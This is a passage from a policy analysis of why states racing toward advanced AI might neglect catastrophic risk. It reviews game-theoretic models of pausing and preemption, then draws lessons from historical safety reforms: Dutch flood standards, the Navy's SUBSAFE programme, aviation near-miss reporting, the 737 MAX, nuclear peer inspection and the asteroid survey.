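| Pauses | 12.3 points | 19.5 points | 1.6 times the benefit of winning |
| Races | 2.7 points | 24.3 points | 8.9 times the benefit of winning |

A state that pauses alone does little for safety, because the rival that keeps racing will probably win, and its system will be just as dangerous as before. The pausing state gives up a large chance of winning to reduce the risk by less than 3 percentage points.

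These thresholds separate three of the four outcomes. Below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect of each other (Safe Harmony). Between the two thresholds, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race (Trust). In the adoption example, the loss from a failure is three times the stake, so evenly matched states with those values would be in the Trust range.

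The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike, and a catastrophe is again three times as bad as winning is good. The leading state is better off pausing even if its rival races, because it would still win about 62% of the time and would cut the risk of catastrophe from 15% to under 6%. The trailing state is better off racing even if the leader pauses, because racing gives it the best chance of catching up.

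If Trump is right that the United States is about a year ahead of China, this result gives him more reason to slow down than he would have in a close race. But it also suggests that China might not slow down too, and a lead measured in months is weak evidence of the probability of winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, citing opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes that governments began to found in 2023. This evidence shows that the subject has become respectable, but not how leaders would weigh the danger against losing the race. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which advocates the prohibition that the paper defends as feasible. However, anyone can check its equations, and they support a pause only under some assumptions.

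They also acknowledge that a state isn't a single player. A governing party facing an election may choose a policy that serves the country badly in the long run, so even a mutual pause that suits both countries could fail because it doesn't suit their leaders.

### How the catastrophe can drop out of the decision

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers the end of a race, when two states are close to deploying AGI and each must decide whether to go first. Under his assumptions, the size of the catastrophe does not affect that decision.

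Let f be the probability that a deployed system fails, W the value of winning, and I the cost of deploying. If a system fails, both states lose L. If it works, the state that deployed it takes the whole prize. The state that goes first can expect

(1 − f) × W − f × L − I

and the state that lets its rival go first can expect

−f × L

The same loss, f × L, appears in both expressions. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

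(1 − f) × W − I

so a state gains by going first whenever (1 − f) × W is greater than I, and L no longer matters.

Suppose f is 30%, W is 100, L is 300 and I is 10. A state that deploys can expect 70 − 90 − 10 = −30 units, and a state that lets its rival deploy can expect −90. The state therefore deploys, although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built the system. If the loss from a failure, L, were 3,000 instead, the state could expect −840 from deploying and −900 from letting its rival deploy, so deploying would still be better by 60 units.

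Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes large enough to make a state deploy first but too small to justify the risk. In this example, it runs from about 14 to 143 units. A larger catastrophe widens the region because it raises the prize needed to justify the risk without changing the prize that triggers deployment.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state waits, its rival will deploy a system that is just as likely to fail. Waiting then doesn't reduce the chance of failure, so Δp in the adoption rule is zero and the size of the loss doesn't affect the decision. The cost c drops out of Abraham and colleagues' game for the same reason when the rival accelerates. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives both sides more reason to wait.

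If waiting makes the rival's system even slightly safer, the size of the loss, L, affects the state's decision again. Suppose a rival that no longer feared being overtaken would test for longer and cut the chance of failure from 30% to 20%. With L at 300, the state expects to lose 60 units by letting the rival go first and 30 by deploying, so it deploys. With L at 1,000, it expects to lose 200 by waiting and 240 by deploying, so it waits. Waiting becomes the better choice once L passes 600.

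The probability of failure never cancels completely, because a state gets no prize if its system fails. If f rises from 30% to 60% for both states, the advantage of going first falls from 60 units to 30, and above 90% it disappears. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow a race, since it would mainly persuade leaders that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But such a disaster could also persuade them that failure is more likely, which under his formula would give them some reason to slow down.

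Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 20% chance of failing and its rival's has a 30% chance. If the loss from a catastrophe (L) is 300 units, the state expects to gain 10 units by deploying and to lose 90 by waiting. Deploying is therefore better by 100 units, and 30 of those come from the state's belief that it is the safer developer. Tan calls this part the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe.

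Each state can believe it is the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong. An agency that plays down the dangers of its own programme encourages this belief, and so does Trump's false claim that China has no guardrails. A leader who accepted both the agency's assurances and Trump's claim would conclude that the worse a catastrophe would be, the faster her country should go. She might sincerely call this strategy, although it rests on a biased estimate of which state is safer.

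Tan suggests changing the payoffs. If a state had to pay a penalty of twice L for a failure it caused, it would deploy only when the two states together could expect to benefit. Guaranteeing the loser about 47% of the prize would have the same effect in the example above. As with liability insurance, no authority can impose either arrangement on a great power, so the states would have to agree to it while each still thought it might lose the race.

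### Does one side's speed change the risk?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that a competitor can do nothing about the danger. In their model, two firms can each speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it grows as the gap widens. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

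In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, a leader that pauses gives safety research time to catch up, which lowers the risk for both. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, but perpetual racing is not stable when the danger is high, because each firm would rather stop than risk losing everything. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. The model assumes that firms care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

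Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In the older model, by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how capable a rival is makes a disaster more likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress for a while has more reason to break an understanding with its rival, because it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. Teams in the older model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond to each other. Governments can change course, so the newer model's assumption that rivals can respond is more realistic for states. Even so, Tan warns that a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

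AI companies go too fast both because they compete for a prize and because each bears only part of the harm its speed may cause. Gan (2026) separates these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He based his numbers on a published scenario, not measurements. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule designed for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

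The contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk, and the harm that each company ignores accounts for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%. These shares are averages, because the result depends on which cause Gan removes first. A government answers for far more people than a company does and may bear more of the loss, so the contest could account for a larger share of the extra risk between states. But a government would still ignore the loss to other countries even if the contest ended.

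Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because its rivals slow down only partly. This agrees with Roussel and colleagues' result for a state that pauses alone.

### Would an unbiased leader race anyway?

In the adoption example, an unbiased leader accepted a measure that cut the risk of failure by 5 points. That assumed the whole world's risk would fall by that much. Suppose the measure makes only her own country's system safer, the rival's system is as dangerous as hers was, and only the first system to arrive matters. Her country had a 50% chance of being first, and the delay reduces it to 40%. The safer system will therefore arrive first only 40% of the time, and the overall risk falls by

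0.4 × 5 = 2 points

which is worth 6 units. The delay still costs 10, so she rejects the measure. She has made no mistake about the probability, counted all the harm and taken full responsibility for it.

If both states adopt the measure and neither falls behind, the risk drops by the full 5 points and neither state's chance of winning changes. The measure is then worth 15 units to the leader, with no loss in the race to offset it. She should therefore be eager for a reliable agreement, even though she refuses to act alone.

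Her choice also depends on how bad she thinks a failure would be compared with defeat. If L were 600 instead of 300, acting alone would be worth 12 units, and she would do it. If she expected her country to be conquered after a defeat, she might put W at 300. The delay would then lose her 30 units, and she would refuse even the original 5-point cut.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is extremely dangerous under the same assumptions its supporters use to justify it, such as that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They say a race would increase the risks of losing control and of war between great powers, and would undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that states that put survival first would prefer to cooperate if they could trust each other.

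This is a good objection to a leader who treats AI as powerful enough to decide a war but too weak to cause a catastrophe. It does not prove that an unbiased leader would hold back. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, whatever the danger. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, risks that build up over time could likewise create conditions for cooperation, though cooperation would not necessarily follow.

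So an unbiased leader might well race, particularly if she thought the risk was low or saw no way to check what the rival was doing. She would still have good reason to adopt safety measures that cause no delay, since Δq is then zero and even a small Δp is a gain. She would also want an accurate estimate of the risk, because without one she couldn't tell which measures were worth the delay.

### Telling bias from strategy

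A refusal to slow down is consistent with both explanations. They make different predictions about what else a government would do.

| Test | A strategic leader | A biased leader |
|---|---|---|
| A safety measure that causes no delay | Adopts it | May ignore it |
| A way to verify a rival's restraint | Pays to develop it | Sees little use for it |
| A growing lead over the rival | Accepts more delay for safety | Changes little |
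| A higher, well-supported estimate of the risk | Reconsiders measures that she had narrowly rejected | Changes little until there is a visible accident |
| Rare dangers that involve no rival | Gives them the weight they deserve | Neglects them too |

Governments can neglect rare disasters without any race. The United States was not in a race over asteroids, yet its spending on the risk of a strike implied a probability thousands of times lower than the scientific estimate. Preparedness for floods and earthquakes also got far less money than relief. A race therefore isn't needed to explain why governments might neglect AI failure, but this doesn't show that the race has no effect. A government could neglect asteroids out of bias and still have strategic reasons for neglecting AI failure.

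The Pentagon's understaffed AI oversight division offers some evidence about why states neglect measures that would cause little delay. Filling its seven vacant posts would not make the US lose a race with China. Inattention seems a simpler explanation for the vacancies than a fear that new staff would later demand slower testing, especially since the related council had stopped meeting under the previous president.

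Hegseth's memo has the same form as the adoption rule, since he weighs the danger of moving too slowly against the danger of imperfect alignment. He gives no estimate of either danger, though he may have had estimates he did not publish.

Refusing an agreement is harder to interpret, because a strategic leader may turn one down when she can't check whether the other side is complying. But she would then have a strong reason to pay for better ways of checking, since a measure that isn't worth adopting alone would be worth 15 units under a reliable agreement. If a government says it cannot trust its rival but spends almost nothing on verification, distrust is probably not its only reason for refusing.

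A leader's public statements could also help distinguish the explanations. Where restraint depends on trust, each state wants to be seen by its rival as fearing a catastrophe, because a state that sees no danger has no reason to hold back. Trump called the danger a hoax, which gave China a reason to expect the United States to race. That would be a poor move for a leader who privately feared AI failure and hoped for mutual restraint, but it makes sense for one who thinks the risk is negligible or has decided that no agreement is possible.

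Internal records could be stronger evidence than any of these clues. If officials had written down their estimates of Δp, L, Δq and W before rejecting a measure, an investigator could check whether they had demanded the same standard of evidence for all four. The investigator could also redo the calculation with an independent estimate of the risk. If the measure would still have failed the test, bias about the risk didn't cause the refusal, even if the officials were biased.

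## What has countered the neglect of rare disasters in other fields?

Governments and industries have overcome the neglect of some rare disasters, occasionally while competing hard with a rival. The best-documented cases concern floods, submarines, airliners, nuclear reactors and asteroids. All of these dangers left more evidence than advanced AI has, so methods for measuring them may not transfer to AI, though methods for getting someone to act on the measurements may transfer better.

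### Dutch flood defences

Until the early twentieth century, Dutch engineers built each dike to withstand the highest flood yet observed there, according to the mathematician David van Dantzig's *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). That rule made no allowance for a higher flood. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder studied fifty years of tides at Hook of Holland and found that high tides became rarer by a constant proportion with each extra centimetre of height, with no sign of a maximum. In 1940 a government committee accepted that floods had no practical upper limit.

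Another engineer, Johan van Veen, had warned of a disaster since the 1930s. Canon van Nederland's *The great flood* relates that almost nobody listened, and that governments kept postponing coastal work because of the Second World War and then reconstruction. *The Disaster in the Netherlands Caused by the Storm Flood* (1953) records, however, that engineers already expected higher floods on statistical grounds and had built new dikes higher. But most of the old dikes were still too low on the night of 31 January 1953, when a storm broke through them in 67 places. The flood killed 1,836 people and did damage worth about a tenth of a year's national income.

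The government appointed a Delta Committee, which asked van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. He treated this as a choice between paying for dikes now and paying for floods later. Suppose a flood destroys everything behind a dike, worth V, and has an annual probability of p₀. Raising the dike by X metres lowers the probability to p₀ × e^(−αX), where α measures how quickly high tides become rarer with height. Raising it costs k per metre, and covering the expected losses of all future years at an interest rate r takes a fund of p₀ × V × e^(−αX) / r. The total to minimise is

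kX + p₀ × V × e^(−αX) / r

and the best increase in height is

X = (1/α) × ln(α × p₀ × V / (r × k))

Van Dantzig's most cautious values were α = 2.6, p₀ = 0.0038, V = 10 billion guilders, k = 42 million guilders and r = 2%. They give an increase of about 1.8 metres over the existing 4.25. Allowing for sinking land and doubling the loss to cover human lives and social disruption brought the height to 6.73 metres. Since the values were unlikely to all be that bad at once, he judged about 6 metres to be safe enough.

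The best dike height depends little on the size of the loss. Doubling V adds only ln 2 / 2.6, or 27 centimetres, because that much extra height halves the chance of a flood. People could therefore disagree widely about the value of the lives behind a dike and still want to build it to nearly the same height. But the calculation needs α, the rate at which the chance of a flood falls with height, which came from decades of tide records. Nobody has comparable records of how much each extra month of testing lowers the chance of AI failure.

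Parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958, and the strictest legal standard came to require dikes to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. Van Dantzig estimated this level at about 5 metres for Hook of Holland, a metre lower than the height he had calculated to be best. Part of the difference arises because a dike that safely withstands 5 metres may survive somewhat more. Kruizinga and Lewis (2018) argue in *How High is High Enough* that the committee made political compromises and presented them as scientific certainty, so parliament never seriously questioned them. Van Dantzig had been more candid, writing that the authorities, not scientists, should decide the final safety factor.

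A legal standard changes what an official has to justify. Before 1953 van Veen had to persuade ministers to act. Now dike managers must report on the condition of their dikes at least every twelve years, parliament sees the results, and any dike that doesn't meet the standard must be strengthened, as the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017) explains. A minister can still delay the work, but can't claim not to have known it was needed.

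The Netherlands has had no flood comparable to that of 1953 in the 73 years since. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even dikes with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 48% chance of lasting that long. The law also did not ensure that all flood defences met its standard. When the rivers rose dangerously in 1995, some were still below it, and the authorities had to evacuate 250,000 people.

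Laws can also fall out of date. When Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues reviewed the Dutch flood standards in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (2014), the economy had grown fivefold since 1953, but most of the legal flood probabilities hadn't changed. Van Dantzig's formula calls for dikes about 60 centimetres higher when the potential loss grows fivefold. A second Delta Committee had recommended making every standard ten times stricter, at a cost of €11.5 billion. Eijgenraam and colleagues found errors in van Dantzig's solution and calculated that only three regions needed stricter standards, at a cost of €3.7 billion. This would cut expected flood damage nationwide from about €300 million to €100 million a year. The cost calculation corrected neglect and also restrained an overreaction.

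New Dutch flood protection standards took effect on 1 January 2017 and must be met by 2050, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision on Flood Risk Management legally embedded* (2016). They limit the probability of a flood instead of specifying a water level, so a dike's strength counts as well as its height. They also limit the risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 a year for everyone living behind the dikes.

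Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport's *Landelijk veiligheidsbeeld primaire keringen* (2023) shows that 62% of the dike sections failed the new standards at the end of 2022. The government had expected many failures, because the standards anticipate conditions in 2050, but the cost was less expected. A letter to parliament, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023), put it at roughly €24 billion, up from an estimate of €8.5–13.8 billion in 2014. At the present rate, the state and the regional water authorities will contribute about €12.6 billion by 2050, little more than half of the possible cost. The law has made the shortfall public, but parliament still has to fund it.

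### Submarines after Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard (Eccles 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*). Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. The reactor then shut down, and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. About 14% were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 joints would have been below standard, but the submarine went back to sea without anyone testing the rest.

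The Navy set up its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, within months. The programme aims only to keep water out of the hull and to make sure the crew can recover if some gets in. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, Congress wanted to know how the programme worked. Sullivan (2003), the officer in charge of its technical requirements, described it in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

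The SUBSAFE programme divides authority among people with different incentives. A submarine's programme manager is responsible for its cost and schedule, but can choose only from options that a separate technical authority has accepted. A safety office then audits the work. If any required evidence is missing, the Navy can withhold certification, and an uncertified submarine may not dive to its full depth. The evidence for each critical part must include measurements or test results that someone else can check; opinions and a good record don't count. The part's paperwork goes back to the original manufacturer and sometimes, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command, to the quarry its metal came from. SUBSAFE requires the people who want to dive to prove that it is safe, whereas engineers at Thiokol had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

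The United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between the First World War and 1963, and has lost one since. The earlier count includes many primitive boats, so the fairest comparison is with the years after 1945, when it lost three in 18 years. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more by now. Chance can hardly explain the difference, but submarines also improved in other ways, and there is no comparable American fleet without the SUBSAFE safety program to show how much of the difference the program made.

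The only submarine lost since, Scorpion, had never received full certification. It sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Under Cold War pressure, the Navy had relaxed its own rule and postponed some of the safety work to get the submarine back to sea sooner. Investigators still dispute what sank it, so the missing work may have made no difference.

That pressure was severe throughout. When Thresher sank, the United States was building missile submarines as fast as it could, commissioning 41 between 1959 and 1967. The Soviet navy was in the same race and kept losing nuclear submarines to accidents, including K-8 in 1970, K-219 in 1986 and Komsomolets in 1989. SUBSAFE is good evidence that a state can let a safety authority delay a weapon without losing an arms race.

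Safety made the Navy's submarines better weapons, an advantage that an AI programme may lack. A submarine that has sunk no longer deters anyone, and one that crews trust can dive deeper. The delay reduced the chance of winning, but the added reliability increased it, so the net effect (Δq in the adoption rule) may have been close to zero. The Navy also bore most of the loss from a sinking, whereas much of the harm from an AI failure could fall on other countries.

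SUBSAFE also depends on honest records, and an agency that demands evidence for every part has to check that the evidence is real. In 2021 the former head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted to three decades of falsifying strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. The Navy found no resulting accident but had to spend heavily to check the ships.

### Near misses in the air

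In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

Congress had just made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the Department of Transportation, so that accident investigators would no longer belong to a department whose decisions they might have to criticise. The Board can recommend changes but can't order them. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, added a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid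 a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports.

Confidential reporting gives the people who know the most less reason to stay silent. A pilot who has made a mistake that nobody noticed gains nothing by admitting it to a regulator who might suspend him. According to guidance quoted by NHTSA (2016), America's road safety agency, the FAA does not want operators to hide mistakes because they fear punishment. Protecting honest reports also weakens deterrence, so the reporting system excludes accidents and crimes.

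Another reform followed two airliner crashes in 1996 that together killed 340 people. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) describes how a White House commission under Vice-President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. To meet it, regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. They use data from accidents and voluntary reports to rank possible precautions, agree on the most valuable, and adopt them voluntarily. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* lists 127 of these measures.

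The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits the team along with new aircraft, new regulations and other work, so the team's share of the improvement is unknown. The commission also chose its goal after an unusually bad year, so some improvement would probably have followed anyway. The goal was set for the rate of fatal accidents, while the 83% figure measures the risk to passengers, which also depends on how many people die in each accident.

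Learning from minor incidents is unusually easy in aviation. American airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a fault that causes one crash in ten million flights may cause dozens of reportable incidents first. The airlines compete for passengers but have little to lose by sharing safety data, since a crash by one of them frightens every airline's customers. AI developers also have many small failures to learn from, but a developer racing its rivals may not want them to know what went wrong.

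Reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA had the best near-miss data in the world, and investigators found that those data already contained more than 15,000 instances of aircraft coming close together there in just over three years, including 85 in which they came very close. Tinsley and colleagues' experiments suggest that the agency might have overlooked the danger partly because each safe pass could look like proof that the route was safe.

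### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation had most of these protections in place when two new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one flown by Lion Air in Indonesia in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Competition had shaped the design. Airbus launched a more efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and the following summer American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, a model from the 1960s, instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added the software to compensate. Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines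 a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. This gave Boeing's staff a reason to make the software seem unimportant.

The FAA should have corrected for that. But for decades it had delegated much of its certification to manufacturers' employees, who knew the aircraft better than its own small staff did. The House of Representatives' transport committee found in its 2020 report on the aircraft that Boeing had withheld important information about the software, including a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing itself judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure.

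Regulators have good reason to delegate, since a regulator that checked everything itself would need thousands more engineers and might still understand the aircraft less well than the manufacturer does. Delegation becomes dangerous when the careers of the employees who certify a product depend on managers who need it to sell. SUBSAFE's technical authority is also part of the same navy as the programme managers it can overrule, but it does not report to them.

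A month after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts calculated that a fault in the flight-control software might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if it was not corrected. The agency reminded pilots how to stop the software and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a repair. The second crash happened before the repair was ready. The estimate had not been enough to ground the aircraft because officials trusted an interim measure that relied on pilots reacting correctly within seconds.

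Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid a crash. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost the company more than $20 billion. Its managers do not seem to have judged that loss likely, but they could see Airbus taking their customers every month. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on how the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it. The FAA then limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build, so the company's growth depended on its quality.

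### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

In the early 1970s, American nuclear regulators worried mainly about one accident, the sudden rupture of a reactor's largest cooling pipe. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for less obvious dangers. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full probabilistic risk analysis of a nuclear plant.

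Analysts who use this method start with something that could go wrong and follow every safeguard that must then work. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years. The main backup fails 1 time in 100, and the emergency backup also fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the core melts with an annual probability of

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. But if whatever disables the main backup also disables the emergency one a tenth of the time, the last figure becomes 0.1 and the risk rises to 1 in 10,000. The analysts can be right about each part of the plant and still be wrong about the total, because they have missed a connection.

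Rasmussen's team estimated the risk of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor each year, and found that small leaks, minor breakdowns and human error contributed more to it than large ruptures did. Critics concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its results, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the summary. This was a fair response to the core-melt estimate, but it also drew attention away from the finding about small leaks.

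Two months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. Almost the same sequence had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but the operators there noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that it could happen again, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island. American power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years by then, so by Rasmussen's estimate, the chance that any of them would have had a core melt was below 5%.

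Although the accident had no clearly established death toll, the electricity companies responded nine months later by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects each plant with teams of experienced staff from other plants, who know where to look for problems because they run similar reactors. It presents its ratings to the companies' chief executives in private, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, called the companies "hostages of each other" in the title of his 1994 book, because an accident at the worst plant could have closed them all. From 1988 the regulator also asked the companies to search every plant for weak points, which they did mostly using Rasmussen's method.

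American reactors have had no core melt since, though as with floods, that proves little by itself. Better evidence is that emergency shutdowns have become far less frequent, and that reactors produced about 90% of their possible output by the early 2000s, compared with 56% in 1980. Safer plants turned out to be more profitable. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no decline in safety, and improvement on some measures, when states opened their electricity markets to competition and companies sold their reactors to new owners.

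Peer inspectors can still miss a serious problem. At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The regulator had let the owner postpone the inspection that would have found the damage. The regulator's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

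Estimating a rare risk may not prevent a disaster if nobody has to act on the estimate. In 2008, staff at the company that ran Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the height the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more research. A tsunami of about that size struck in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. The safety regulator was part of the same ministry that promoted nuclear power.

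### Looking for asteroids

American politicians began to act on asteroids even though their country had suffered no asteroid disaster and there was no record of an asteroid destroying a city anywhere. Congress asked NASA for a study in 1990. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, leaving dark marks as large as the Earth, and a House committee pressed NASA for a plan to find dangerous objects. In 1998 NASA accepted a goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. In 2005 Congress extended the goal by law to asteroids at least 140 metres wide, with a deadline of 2020.

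A survey lowers the risk by replacing a general probability of impact with knowledge of individual asteroids' paths. Once astronomers have found 90% of large asteroids and calculated that none will hit the Earth in the next century, only the remaining tenth could hit without warning in that time. If they do find one on course for the Earth, decades of warning make it possible to deflect it. NASA tested deflection in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

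NASA announced in 2011 that astronomers had found more than 90% of the kilometre-wide asteroids, a few years late. They are further behind on the second goal, having found fewer than half of the 140-metre asteroids by 2025, five years after the deadline. Congress had ordered the survey without funding it. NASA spent only about $4 million on the work in 2009, according to its inspector general. It spent ten times as much in 2014, the year after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people.

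Asteroids were politically easy because nobody profits from them, no company had to slow down, and no rival gained an advantage while NASA searched. Scientists could give Congress a credible probability of an impact and a known price for a telescope. The comet also gave people a vivid image of the danger without killing anyone. The survey shows that politicians will sometimes fund protection against a disaster nobody has experienced, but only when they have to give up very little.

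### Describing the same risk over a longer period

These reforms all changed institutions. A much less expensive approach, which Posner also suggested for asteroids, is to add up a small risk over a longer period. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978, when few Americans wore seat belts. The chance of dying on one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, which seems too small to bother fastening a belt. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, the chance of dying was about 1%, and the chance of a disabling injury was about a third. Among people who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 10% of those who saw the single-trip figures.

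These were only intentions, which are easy to state. Actual seat belt use stayed low, at about 14% in the early 1980s, until states began requiring it in 1984. It is now above 90%. Better presentation of the risk may have helped win support for those laws, but most drivers started wearing seat belts only after the laws passed.

In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) report six experiments with high stakes and real payments. Considering a risk over a longer period had as large an effect when people decided from experience as when they decided from a description, even though participants in earlier experiments had come to ignore the odds they had read once they had some experience. The effect weakened over very long periods because people became less sensitive to the size of the probability.

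A summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, shows how slowly the risk of a very rare danger adds up. An annual flood risk of 0.1% comes to only 1% over ten years and takes 200 years to reach 18%. A period that long may mean little to a homeowner and even less to a minister.

The method is unlikely to work on everyone. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 4%, so someone who bought protection every year for ten years would pay a total of up to 40% of the possible loss. The ten-year chance of 9.6% gets a weight of about 17%, so the same person would pay less than half as much for ten years' protection bought at once. A longer period should therefore reduce spending by people who exaggerate small probabilities and increase spending by those who treat 1% as zero. McClelland and colleagues found both kinds of people in the same experiment,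 so an adviser would have to know which kind the leader was.

The choice of period greatly changes how large the risk from AI appears. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2% risk estimate for slow AI progress covers the years to 2100. That comes to only about 0.1% in a four-year term if the risk is spread evenly over time, which few people expect of AI. A leader who hears the smaller figure may stop listening, but the larger one can mislead her unless the adviser also adds up the cost of protection over the same years.

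### What the cases have in common

| Remedy | Disaster first? | Competition at the time | Evidence people could learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch flood standards | Yes, in 1953 | None | Decades of tide records |
| SUBSAFE | Yes, in 1963 | Arms race with the Soviet Union | Faulty parts and earlier sinkings |
| Confidential reporting and the airline safety team | Yes, in 1974 and 1996 | Airlines competing for passengers | Thousands of small incidents |
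| Nuclear peer inspection | Yes, a melted core but no clear death toll | Little at first, later open markets | Shutdowns and breakdowns |
| Asteroid survey | No | None | Craters and visible asteroids |

The asteroid survey is the only reform here that began without an accident in the country or industry concerned. In several of the other cases, someone had identified the danger before the disaster. Van Veen had drawn up his plan, the shipyard had found bad joints in Thresher, and an engineer had warned about the reactor valve. These disasters seem to have brought more political attention than new information.

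Once the Dutch had legal flood standards and a duty to test them, near-floods and an economic review were enough to produce the stricter standards of 2017. Rasmussen's method already existed when an accident persuaded regulators to use it widely. A government that can't yet win support for expensive protection against AI failure might therefore prepare the laws and methods it would want after one. This helps only with failures that leave a government able to reform.

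SUBSAFE is the best evidence that a remedy can survive competition between states, while the 737 MAX best shows that competition can weaken one. The people responsible for both had strong reasons to avoid a disaster. One important difference was that a submarine's programme manager could not overrule the technical authority, whereas Boeing employees handled much of the MAX's certification. Two cases are too few to prove that this explains the different outcomes, and the Navy also had no shareholders and could spend public money on a delay.

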